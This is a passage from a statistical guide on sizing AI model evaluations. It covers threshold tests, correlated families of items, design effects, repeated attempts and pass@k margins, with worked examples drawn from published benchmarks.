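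n = [(z_α√(p₀q₀) + z_β√(p₁q₁))/(p₁ − p₀)]²,

with z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842. In the example, the top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.218 = 0.677. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 184 items.

The same formula gives 619 items when 1/4 replaces both variances, so a developer who used this worst case would write more than three times as many items as needed. The worst case adds almost no items when pass rates are near one half. Showing that a model passes more than 50% of items when its true pass rate is 55% takes 617 items with the correct variances and 619 with 1/4.

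Swapping the two hypotheses changes the required number of items. If the evaluator instead wants to show that a model passes more than 5% of the tasks when the truth is 10%, the larger multiplier goes with the smaller variance, and the required number falls from 184 to 150. The evaluator should choose which claim to prove based on the purpose of the test, not on which version needs fewer items.

### Checking the threshold test exactly

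Passes come in whole numbers, so the evaluator can't place the cut-off exactly at c. With 184 items, c corresponds to 11.7 passes, so the evaluator clears the model if it passes 11 or fewer. The binomial distribution gives the actual error rates.

| Items | Most passes that still clear the model | Chance of clearing at a 10% pass rate | Power at a 5% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 | 11 | 4.9% | 81.3% |
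| 184 | 11 | 3.8% | 78.8% |
| 190 | 11 | 2.8% | 75.6% |
| 191 | 12 | 4.9% | 83.8% |
| 202 | 12 | 2.9% | 78.7% |
| 203 | 13 | 4.9% | 85.9% |

The approximation gives 184 items, which give slightly less than 80% power, although 179 items are enough. Adding items can lower the power because the limit stays at 11 passes until the test reaches 191 items, while each extra item gives the model another chance to exceed it.

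*power oneproportion*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata, shows the same saw-toothed pattern in a medical example with a null rate of 0.3 and an alternative of 0.5. The normal approximation gives a sample size of 44 patients. The exact power is 80.9% with 47 patients but drops to 76.5% with 48. The manual cites advice from the statisticians Chernick and Liu to pick the smallest size from which the power stays at or above the target, which is 54 in this example.

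For the developer's test, that rule gives 203 items. A simple correction gives almost the same answer. *Sample sizes required*, a page of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, recommends adding 1/δ to the formula's result, where δ is the difference between the two rates. With δ = 0.05, that adds 20 items, for a total of 204.

A developer who knows exactly how many items will be scored can use 179. But evaluators often have to drop an item because its grading script is broken or the task turns out to be impossible. If a test planned with 191 items loses one, its power falls from 83.8% to 75.6%. Losing an item does not lower power that far as long as at least 203 remain.

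### When the model passes nothing

A model often fails every item of a test for a dangerous capability. If its true pass rate is p, the chance of failing all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this chance is below 5%, the evaluator can exclude a pass rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. This requires at least 29 items for a pass rate of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. The approximation 3/p gives 30, 60 and 300.

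No variance bound enters this calculation, and the worst-case variance of 1/4 would be far too large for a rate of a few percent.

An evaluation needs at least 59 items to exclude a true pass rate of 5%, and with exactly 59 the model must fail every one. A model with a true pass rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of doing so. For an 80% chance, its true pass rate must be below about 0.4%. An evaluator who expects occasional passes can write more items, so that the evaluation can still exclude 5% if the model passes a few.

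| Items needed to exclude a 5% pass rate | Passes allowed | Chance of success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before running the model. Starting with 59 items, seeing one pass and then adding 34 more gives the model two chances to qualify, so the error rate can exceed 5%.

### The assumed true rate

A threshold test doesn't need an estimate of the variance, but it does need a value for p₁, and the number of items required can depend heavily on that value. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) calculates the sample sizes for testing a program that classifies the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. One requirement was that the program recognize more than 91% of the critical cases. Here, each critical message is an item, and the program passes it by labeling it critical.

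Bayizere counted the requirement as met only if the lower end of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval was above 0.91, which allows a 2.5% error rate on that side. Power can dip as items are added, so Bayizere required it to be at least 80% at the chosen size and at each of the next nine sizes.

| Assumed true rate | Distance from 0.91 | Items, exact (Bayizere) | Items, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
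| 0.97 | 0.06 | 145 | 138 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 365 | 347 |
| 0.93 | 0.02 | 1,535 | 1,505 |

The formula comes within about 5% of the exact sizes in every row, so the choice of method hardly matters here. The assumed rate changes the size by a factor of more than ten. Most of that change comes from the rate's distance to the threshold. The formula divides by the square of this distance, so cutting it to a third multiplies the size by nine. The higher variance at 0.93 accounts for the rest.

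A wrong assumption about the true rate can leave the test with little chance of reaching a verdict. If the evaluator plans for a true rate of 0.95 and writes 365 items, but the program's true rate is 0.93, the program has only about a one in four chance of demonstrating that it meets the requirement. The test will probably give no verdict, even though the program does meet the requirement.

Bayizere found the same sensitivity for a rare and serious error, labeling a critical case as routine, which was supposed to happen less than 1% of the time. If the program makes no such error, 368 cases are enough to show this. That is more than the 299 above because the permitted chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is below 1% is 2.5% instead of 5%. But 80% power requires 720 cases if the program's true error rate is 0.2%, and 2,470 if it is 0.5%.

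An evaluator who doesn't know the variance can use its maximum of 1/4, but p₁ has no usable worst case, because the required number of items grows without limit as the true rate approaches the threshold. The evaluator has to decide how far from the threshold a model must be before missing the verdict would matter. That decision should be based on the purpose of the test rather than on a forecast of the model's score. A developer content to clear only models with pass rates of 5% or less can plan for 5%, even if the current model might be at 8%, as long as everyone understands that a model at 8% will probably not get a verdict.

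The coding team could test whether a model passes more than half of its tasks. With 600 independent tasks and a 5% false-positive rate, the team would have a 79% chance of showing this if the model's true pass rate were 0.55, and a 43% chance if it were 0.53. But the tasks come in families of five that share a codebase, so they may not be independent, and the team can't yet rely on either figure.

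## When items are correlated with one another

The previous section's sizes come from dividing the variance of one item by the number of items, which is correct only when the items are independent. For tasks that share a codebase, the coding team needs a formula for the variance of an average of correlated scores.

### The variance of an average

The *covariance* of two scores is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the scores tend to be high together and zero if they are unrelated. The covariance of a score with itself is its variance. Squaring the error of an average of n scores gives one term for each ordered pair of items, so

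variance of the average = (sum of all n² covariances)/n².

Of these n² covariances, n are the variances of single items, each at most 1/4. The rest are between different items. If the items are independent, those are all zero, and the variance of the average is at most (n × 1/4)/n² = 1/(4n). If all items pass or fail together and the pass rate is one half, every covariance is 1/4, and the variance of the average is 1/4 however large n is.

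The Popoviciu bound holds for every item whether or not the items are correlated. But with 600 items, the worst-case margin of error is 4 points if they are independent and 98 points if they are perfectly correlated, so the item-level bound alone isn't enough to size a test.

Even a weak correlation limits how much adding items can shrink the margin if it links every pair of items. Suppose all tasks run in the same simulated office, and a model may or may not cope well with the office's software. If this gives every two tasks a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average at a pass rate of one half is 0.25 × (0.01 + 0.99/n). This variance never falls below 0.0025, so the margin stays above 9.8 points even with a million tasks.

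### The design effect

Most tests have many families with no link between them. Suppose there are J independent families of m items each, so n = Jm. Each item has variance σ² and a covariance of ρ_f σ² with each of the m − 1 other items in its family. Its contribution to the sum is σ² + (m − 1)ρ_f σ². Adding up n such contributions and dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_f].

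The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing n by the design effect gives the *effective number of items*, the number of independent items that would be equally precise. For the coding team's 120 families of five, the worst-case figures are:

| ρ_f | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Margin |
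|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 600 | 4.0 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 429 | 4.7 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 273 | 5.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 200 | 6.9 points |
| 1 | 5 | 120 | 8.9 points |

Correlation also reduces the power of threshold tests. If tasks are independent, the team has a 79% chance of showing that a model with a pass rate of 0.55 passes more than half of such tasks. The chance falls to about 50% when ρ_f = 0.3.

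One way to interpret ρ_f is to assume that each family has its own pass rate and that its items are otherwise independent. The covariance between two items in a family is then the variance of pass rates across families, and ρ_f is that variance divided by the total variance σ². If the families are codebases and a model passes half of all tasks, ρ_f = 0.1 means that pass rates across codebases have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and ρ_f = 0.3 means 27 points. At ρ_f = 1, the model passes either every task in a codebase or none.

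### Sizing without knowing the correlation

Before any model has run, ρ_f is as unknown as the pass rate. But a family's average score also lies between 0 and 1, so Popoviciu's inequality limits its variance to 1/4. The test score is the average of J independent family averages, and its variance is therefore at most

1/(4J).

This is the same as setting ρ_f to 1. The number of families replaces the number of items, so a margin of 5 points requires 385 families (or 738 under Hoeffding's inequality). The coding team's 120 families guarantee a margin of 8.9 points, no matter how many tasks each family contains.

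If family j has m_j items, its average has a weight of m_j/n in the score, and the bound becomes

Σm_j²/(4n²).

Uneven family sizes make the guaranteed margin larger. If half of the team's 120 codebases had nine tasks and the other half had one, the total would still be 600, but the guaranteed margin would be 11.5 points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* recommends using the average family size in the design effect when sizes differ, which works if the sizes don't differ much. The exact value of m is Σm_j²/n, which is 8.2 in this example instead of 5. The team could instead average the 120 family scores with equal weights. That restores the bound of 1/(4J), but it measures performance on a typical codebase, which may differ from performance on a typical task.

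The item count can be misleading when a program generates the items. Bayizere's evaluation set for the Kinyarwanda triage program had 17,942 rows, all built from nine sentences by varying the greeting, the time expression and the closing line. The worst-case margin would be 0.7 points if the rows were independent, but with nine families of rows, one per sentence, it is at least 33 points. Bayizere's planned sample sizes also assume independence, so Bayizere calls them "a floor on a floor".

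If ρ_f is below 1, increasing the number of items per family, m, lowers the variance of the score towards ρ_f σ²/J, but never below it. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, derive a check for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. If a trial would need n independent patients, the number of groups must exceed n × ρ_f. In their example, a trial of support for breastfeeding would need 385 women in each arm if their outcomes were independent, but has only 20 midwifery teams per arm. With a correlation of 0.005, 22 women per team are enough. With a correlation of 0.07, each arm would need at least 27 teams, so no number of women per team is enough.

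The coding team can use the same check. A margin of 5 points requires 385 independent tasks in the worst case, so 120 codebases can reach it only if ρ_f is below 0.31. The team would need eight tasks per codebase if ρ_f were 0.2, and nearly 60 if it were 0.3.

New families usually cost more than new items, because somebody has to find a codebase or write a passage first. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

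m = √[(cost of starting a family/cost of an item) × (1 − ρ_f)/ρ_f].

If preparing a codebase costs ten times as much as writing one task, the best number of tasks per codebase is about five at ρ_f = 0.3 and two at ρ_f = 0.74. A planner who wants a guarantee that holds for any ρ_f should write one item per family and spend the rest of the budget on more families.

### Family effects in real tests

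In 2024, Miller measured family effects on three established tests, using Anthropic's models. One of them, MGSM, has 250 school math problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The standard error of the score would be 0.86 points if the questions were independent, but it is 1.62 points after correcting for families.

A planner who ignored families would have calculated a worst-case standard error of 0.5/√2,500, or 1.0 point. The corrected figure is 62% higher, so the item-level calculation did not give a true upper bound. Using the 250 families as the sample size instead gives 0.5/√250, or 3.2 points, about twice the corrected figure.

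The ratio of the two measured standard errors is 1.88, and its square, about 3.5, is the design effect. Since each family has ten questions, 1 + 9ρ_f ≈ 3.5, so ρ_f is about 0.28.

| | MGSM | DROP | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,500 | 9,622 | 3,498 |
| Families | 250 | 588 | 1,045 |
| Standard error if independent | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Standard error corrected for families | 1.62 | 1.34 | 0.51 |
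| Worst case for independent items | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst case for equal families | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Approximate ρ_f | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions on each passage. Their families vary in size, so the true family-level worst cases are higher than the table shows and the values of ρ_f are probably somewhat lower. DROP also gives partial credit, so its variance isn't p(1 − p), but both bounds still hold. The correction triples the standard error on DROP but hardly changes it on RACE-H, where families are small and weakly correlated.

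Miller's correction requires only the results and the family labels. The evaluator subtracts the overall score from each item's score and adds up the differences within each family. The evaluator then squares these family totals, adds up the squares, divides by n², and takes the square root. For model A's ten scores in the first section, the family totals are 0.6, 0.6, −1.4, 0.6 and −0.4. Their squares add up to 3.2, so the result is √(3.2/100) = 0.179, as given in that section.

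This kind of correction needs many families. Qiu tested a closely related method, which resamples whole families from the results. With 100 math problems from ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two repositories, they contained it 53% of the time, and with a single repository they never did, because there was only one family to resample. An evaluator who uses too few families can't correct the problem afterwards with the same data.

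Other measured correlations vary widely. Qiu's math problems were made from templates by changing the names and numbers, and ρ_f for problems from the same template was about 0.74. Drawing 100 problems from 10 templates instead of 100 templates raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 points. For tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, ρ_f was only about 0.04, and much of that came from some repositories having harder tasks than others.

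At the other extreme, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert rules for *DiagnosticIQ*. They found a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule, and estimated the effective number of questions at about 130. Correcting for this widened the margin from 1.2 to about 7.5 points, which is close to the worst-case bound of 9.0 points for 118 equal families.

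Near-copies of one question tend to be strongly correlated, while items that only share a setting may be almost independent. If the coding team's codebases resemble the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, its margin will be about 4.3 points. But the margin may be larger, because five tasks that one person wrote around one codebase may be more alike than bugs that many programmers reported over several years.

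Planners who have to guess ρ_f can limit the harm from a bad guess by keeping families small. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) plan a test of whether models treat Iraqi social groups alike. They had not run any model when they set its size, and they assumed a correlation of 0.3 for templates with two pairs of prompts, which gives a design effect of 1.3. The design effect can be at most 2, so a wrong guess can make the standard error at most 24% higher than planned. With 45 items per family, the same guess would make it 69% higher if the true correlation were 0.9.

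### The subjects of MMLU

Large families can matter even when the correlation is weak. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, an average of about 246 per subject. In *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026) ran six small open models, three from Google's Gemma series and three from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, on all the questions. Accuracy varied widely by subject. The best of the six, Qwen3 8B, answered 94% of questions correctly in its strongest subject and 45% in its weakest.

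To check that these differences were more than luck, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions in half 500 times and compared a model's accuracy on the two halves. Subjects that were easy for a model in one half were mostly easy in the other. Within the test's four broad domains, such as the humanities, the average correlation between halves ranged from 0.66 to 0.95.

Their statistical model draws each subject's pass rate at random from a beta distribution, with parameters a and b fitted to the pass rates in its domain, and treats the questions within a subject as independent given that rate. They bound the variance between subjects by 1/(4(a + b + 1)). In this model, the within-family correlation ρ_f is 1/(a + b + 1), so their bound is the Popoviciu bound of 1/4 multiplied by ρ_f.

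Treating all the questions as independent gives 95% margins of 0.72 to 0.83 points for the six models. Treating the subjects as random gives margins of 3.29 to 5.26 points. Part of the increase arises because Lin and colleagues use a guaranteed bound, which multiplies the standard deviation by 2.72 instead of 1.96. With 1.96, their margins would be about 2.4 to 3.8 points, still three to five times the usual ones. They also give every subject equal weight, while the usual calculation gives every question equal weight.

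The correlations behind this are small. Dividing the variance of a model's subject accuracies by the variance of its scores gives a rough ρ_f of 0.04 to 0.12. But each question shares a subject with about 245 others, so the design effect is roughly 10 to 30. Without an estimate of ρ_f, the bound would give a margin of 13 points for 57 equally weighted subjects.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one set of results can't prove their model, and that their margins leave out the uncertainty in the fitted distributions. A more basic objection is that nobody drew the 57 subjects at random. If a new edition of MMLU would cover the same subjects, the differences between them are a fixed feature of the test and add no uncertainty to its score. The wider margins are right for an evaluator who wants to know how a model would do on academic subjects in general, including those MMLU leaves out.

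Qiu compared two ways of drawing problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems sorted into 35 combinations of topic and difficulty. Intervals that assumed independence contained the target only 58% of the time when Qiu drew whole combinations at random, so that the mix changed from draw to draw, but 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. The problems and the model's answers were the same in both cases.

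### Random subsets of a fixed benchmark

An evaluator may only want to estimate a model's score on an entire existing benchmark without running all of it. Correlations between items then don't matter, provided that the evaluator picks the items individually and at random.

Suppose the benchmark has N items and the evaluator runs n of them. The error is the subset's average minus the average over all N items. Each chosen item enters this difference with a weight of 1/n − 1/N, and each item left out has a weight of −1/N. The weights add up to zero. If some shared factor raises a model's chance of passing every item by 5 points, it raises both averages by 5 points and the difference stays the same. Lin and colleagues prove that the dependence term in their bound cancels for this reason, which leaves a 95% margin of

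√[ln(40) × (N − n)/(2nN)].

The formula guarantees a margin of 4.14 points for 1,000 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and 1.54 points for 5,000. Lin and colleagues calculated the actual errors of random 1,000-question subsets for the six models. On average across the models, 95% of the errors were within 2.86 points. For the least favorable model, 95% were within 2.99 points.

A factor that affects only one subject does not cancel in this way, but the guarantee still holds. Once we fix the model's answers to all 14,042 questions, only the evaluator's choice of questions is random. R. J. Serfling's 1974 inequality covers random draws from any fixed list, whatever pattern the scores follow, and also gives 4.14 points.

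The item-level variance bound of 1/4 works well for this purpose. The usual formula for sampling from a finite list multiplies the variance of the average by (N − n)/(N − 1). With 1/4 as the item variance, the formula gives a margin of 2.99 points for 1,000 questions, the same as the largest of the six measured values.

The result does not apply if the evaluator picks whole subjects or templates at random, because the items then enter the subset in groups. It also covers only how far the subset's score is from the score on the full set of items, not how far it is from the model's accuracy on academic subjects in general.

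### Deciding what counts as a family

All the family bounds assume that the families are independent of one another, so the planner has to decide which items belong together. That decision should come before the first run, because an evaluator who waits for the results can choose whichever grouping gives the narrowest interval. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, that even using a statistical test in good faith to find the right grouping makes later false alarms more common. Alseelawi and Aljumaily fixed the template group in advance as their unit of analysis.

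To distinguish families from fixed categories, a team can ask what would change if it wrote the whole test again. New codebases, passages or templates would replace the old ones, so these are families. The ten languages of MGSM would probably stay the same, so they are fixed categories. Treating them as families would leave ten families and a worst-case margin of 31 points. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone can't settle this question, because the answer depends on how the sample came about and what the researcher wants to learn.

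The best evidence that items share a source is a record of how the authors made each one. Software that looks for similar wording can miss a shared source. Bayizere gives two Kinyarwanda sentences that describe the same symptoms, one in the first person and one in the third. Their word overlap is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.85 that the project's duplicate check requires, so only the authoring record shows that they belong to the same family.

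Families can also belong to larger families. The math problems in Qiu's experiments came from 250 templates, but those templates were based on only 100 original questions, at up to three levels of difficulty. Qiu first kept each template's problems together when dividing the data into a pilot and a main test, then found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the main test through another template. Dividing the data by original question fixed the problem.

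Grouping too finely makes intervals too narrow. In economics, where researchers often have to choose between, say, classrooms and schools, Cai (2021), in *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering*, cites simulations in which ignoring such links produced up to ten times the intended rate of false positives. Grouping too coarsely usually makes intervals wider than necessary. It can also make them unreliable when few groups remain. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two common rules, which are to use the coarsest feasible grouping or the one that gives the largest standard error. They warn that the first is dangerous with few groups. The second needs results, so a planner can't apply it yet. (Grouping also affects model rankings, as *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found on a harder version of MMLU.)

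Suppose the coding team finds that its 120 codebases use only 20 software frameworks, with six codebases for each. Assume a correlation of 0.3 between tasks from the same codebase and 0.05 between tasks from different codebases with the same framework. Each task shares its codebase with four other tasks and only its framework with 25 more, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.05 = 3.45. The worst-case margin is 7.4 points, compared with 5.9 if the team overlooks the frameworks. The 25 tasks from other codebases add slightly more variance than the four from the same codebase, despite their lower correlation. If the team assumes nothing about the correlations, it can guarantee only a margin of 22 points with 20 frameworks, so its next tasks should come from frameworks that the test does not yet cover.

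## Repeated attempts at the same item

Writing tasks for a new framework takes skilled work, while rerunning a model on the 600 existing tasks takes only computing time. More attempts at the same tasks reduce the within-item variance but not the between-item variance, and before the first run a planner doesn't know how much each contributes to the total.

### Splitting the variance

Let pᵢ be the model's chance of passing item i on a single attempt. The result of that attempt has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The within-item variance, V_within, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the item population, and the between-item variance, V_between, is the variance of the pᵢ themselves. If the pᵢ have an average of μ and their squares have an average of s, then V_within = μ − s and V_between = s − μ², so

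V_between + V_within = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ).

This is a case of the *law of total variance*. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts, with a between-item variance of 0.188 and a within-item variance of 0.055. These add up to 0.243, and 0.596 × 0.404 is 0.241. (The small gap comes from dividing by n − 1.)

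If the model attempts each item K times and the attempts are independent, averaging them divides only the within-item part:

variance of an item's average = V_between + V_within/K.

Dividing this by the number of independent items, n, gives the variance of the model's score.

### What repeats can guarantee

The first section compared two models with a pass rate of one half. The first model's result on a given item never changes, so V_between is 1/4, V_within is 0, and a thousand attempts per item leave the variance at 1/4. The second model has an even chance of passing every item, so V_between is 0 and V_within is 1/4. K attempts per item then divide the variance by K, and ten attempts at each of 60 items give as precise an estimate as one attempt at each of 600.

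An item's average over K attempts lies between 0 and 1 for any K, so Popoviciu's inequality still bounds the variance of these averages at 1/4. A model that always passes half the items and always fails the rest reaches this bound, and a planner can't rule out such a model. The worst-case margin for 600 independent items is therefore 4.0 points, whether each is attempted once or a hundred times. If the pass rate μ is known, the Bhatia–Davis bound is μ(1 − μ), which also doesn't depend on K. Neither bound can justify running repeats instead of adding items.

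If the list of items is fixed, however, only the within-item variance creates uncertainty. It is at most 1/4, so the variance of the score is at most 1/(4nK). The coding team could guarantee a margin of 1.8 points for the model's pass rate on its particular 600 tasks by making five attempts at each.

The true margin for a fixed list may be much smaller. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, study systems that generate several answers to a question and keep the one a scoring program rates highest. With 64 answers per question, about three quarters of the variance in whether the kept answer is correct lies between questions. Visiting every question equally often removes that part of the variance, but the evaluator benefits only if the interval accounts for the reduction. They found that an exact binomial interval needs just as many answers as it would if the questions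 were drawn at random.

### How much repeats help

Miller's example, in which the chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, lies between the two extremes, with a V_between of 1/12 and a V_within of 1/6.

| Attempts per item | Variance of an item's average | Reduction | Margin for 600 independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | 0% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | 33% | 3.3 points |
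| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | 50% | 2.8 points |
| 6 | 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9 | 56% | 2.7 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 67% | 2.3 points |

Making four attempts at each of the 600 tasks, instead of one, halves the variance, as would making one attempt at each of 1,200 tasks. But four attempts per task take 2,400 attempts in total, and using those on 2,400 separate tasks would reduce the margin of error to 2.0 points.

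Repeats can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + V_within/V_between. This limit is 3 in Miller's example, but Zhou and colleagues measured much lower values. Across the models they tested, excluding two that ran with different settings, the median was 1.34 and the range was 1.05 to 1.71. For the median model, unlimited attempts would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. On average, the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repeats to average out.

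Those figures come from one test at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Zhou and colleagues caution that the factor may be higher at other temperatures or on tests with more items of medium difficulty. The factor is 1 divided by the correlation between repeated attempts, so the correlation of 0.48 in the ClawsBench pilot implies a factor of about 2.1.

Family effects reduce the benefit further. Suppose the coding team's tasks have Miller's evenly spread difficulty and a within-family correlation of 0.3 for single attempts. Unlimited repeats would then lower the margin from 5.9 to 5.0 points, a 16% reduction, compared with 42% if the tasks were independent. Repeats remove the same amount of variance in both cases, but they don't reduce the covariance between tasks from the same codebase.

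Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove within-item variance, because this can turn that variance into between-item variance. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. On a true/false test where the chances of passing each item are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model would always pass the items it used to pass more than half of the time, and always fail the others. V_between would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats would no longer help. The pass rate can change too. If the chances were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the pass rate would rise from 2/3 to 3/4.

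Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make results repeatable. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis and colleagues (2025) ran the same systems many times at several temperatures and found that scores varied about as much at zero as at 0.7. A planner therefore can't assume V_within is zero at this setting.

On some multiple-choice tests, a single run can replace repeated attempts. If the model answers without first writing out its reasoning, the evaluator can read off the probability it assigns to the correct option. That probability is exactly pᵢ, which repeated attempts only estimate.

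### Choosing the number of attempts

Suppose writing an item costs c_item and running one attempt costs c_attempt. A test with n items and K attempts at each costs n(c_item + K × c_attempt). Multiplying this by the variance of the score cancels n and leaves

(V_between + V_within/K) × (c_item + K × c_attempt).

The best K for any budget makes this product as small as possible. Multiplied out, it has only two terms that depend on K. One is K × V_between × c_attempt, which grows with K, and the other is V_within × c_item/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

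K = √[(V_within/V_between) × (c_item/c_attempt)].

This has the same form as the rule for the number of items per family, because attempts at one item behave like items in a family. If writing an item costs 100 times as much as running an attempt, the best K is about 14 in Miller's example, where V_within/V_between is 2. The best K is about 6 when the ratio is 0.34, the median Zhou and colleagues measured.

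When the items already exist and only attempts cost money, the formula gives a K below 1, so the evaluator should run each item once and use as many items as possible. In an MMLU experiment with a fixed number of model calls, reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), moving calls from repeats to more questions and different prompt wordings roughly halved the error.

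A pilot has to estimate the ratio V_within/V_between, which requires at least two attempts per item. With exactly two, V_within is half the share of items on which the attempts disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items and the pass rate is 0.6, V_within is 0.05, V_between is about 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19, and the ratio is about 0.26.

A rough estimate is enough, because precision changes slowly around the best K. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much wider the interval is with five attempts than with the best number. If problems cost ten times more than assumed, the best number is about 16 and the interval is 1.3% wider. If they cost ten times less, the best number is about 1.6 and the interval is 9% wider.

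Without a pilot, the worst case is V_within = 0, which favors a single attempt. But when items are expensive, a few repeats add little to the cost. If an item costs as much as 100 attempts, going from one attempt to five raises the cost per item from 101 to 105. The same budget then covers 4% fewer items, which widens the guaranteed margin by 2%, but the variance of an item's average falls by 53% if difficulty is evenly spread, or by about 20% at the median ratio of 0.34. Repeats are therefore worthwhile for a team with costly items, as long as it still sizes the test with the worst-case variance of 1/4. They may be more useful for comparing two models, where Wang found that answer noise typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions.

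### Counting answers as items

Five attempts at each of 600 tasks produce 3,000 results, but a *pooled* standard error computed with n = 3,000 treats repeated attempts at a task as if they were new tasks. If K is the number of attempts per item and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same item, the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)ρ, and the pooled standard error is too small by the square root of that factor.

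Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with evenly spread difficulty and 20 attempts at each. The pooled standard error was 0.025, but the correct one was 0.073, nearly three times as large. As attempts per task increase, the pooled standard error shrinks towards zero, while the correct one levels off because there are still only 20 tasks.

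Pooling also gives the wrong interval for a fixed list of problems. For GPT-4.1, Zhou and colleagues calculated a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide from 495 results on 99 problems. The correct width was 18.2 points for performance on new problems and 4.1 points for performance on the same 99 problems. In their simulations, pooled intervals contained the population pass rate only 60% to 72% of the time.

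The remedy is to average the attempts at each item and treat the n averages as the scores. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the correct standard error for independent items, and it includes both parts of the variance. An evaluator who prefers resampling should draw whole items, keeping each item's attempts together. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests AI agents on business tasks, does this with 20 attempts per task.

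### Worst-case margins for pass@k

Some evaluations report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item passes. For an item with a pass chance of pᵢ, this is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Evaluators usually make K attempts, with K larger than k, and count the passes, c. The estimate for the item is then

1 − C(K − c, k)/C(K, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one pass. With four attempts, one pass and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the pass, so the estimate is 0.5.

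Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, used a worst-case variance for this estimate. They compared ways of generating text with diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of an answer in any order. For a given pass chance p, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible c, and hence the variance of the estimate. They took the largest variance over all p and calculated

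largest standard error = √(largest variance/n),

where n is the number of problems. The margin is 1.96 times that.

With K = 32 and k = 16, the largest variance is about 0.106, and it occurs when the model passes about 3.5% of its attempts. It is below 1/4 because the 32 attempts average out some of the noise. If K equals k, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and the largest variance is 1/4 again. The largest variance is the same for *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts pass, because exchanging passes and fails turns one variance formula into the other, as Milletarì and Kundu show.

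The table's middle columns give the margins Fang and colleagues report, in percentage points. The last column applies Popoviciu's bound of 1/4 to each problem's estimate, treating the problems as independent draws from a population.

| Test | Problems | K = 128, k = 32 | K = 32, k = 16 | Item population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 974 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
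| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 | 7.9 | – | 17.9 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that they made enough attempts to isolate their measurements from sampling noise. Their margins support this only for the problems on each list, because the calculation assumes that the problems are fixed and only the model's answers vary. If the problems are a sample from a larger set, the variance also includes differences in pass@k between problems, which extra attempts don't reduce.

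The Bhatia–Davis bound gives a tighter margin for the population when the result is near 0 or 1. The new method's pass@32 was 0.344 on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 0.962 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Using these scores as μ in μ(1 − μ) gives margins of 17.0 and 2.9 points. The HumanEval margin is below even the 3.4 points that the table gives for the fixed list, because few problems can have the worst-case pass chance when the average pass@32 is so high.

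## How many items a comparison of two models needs

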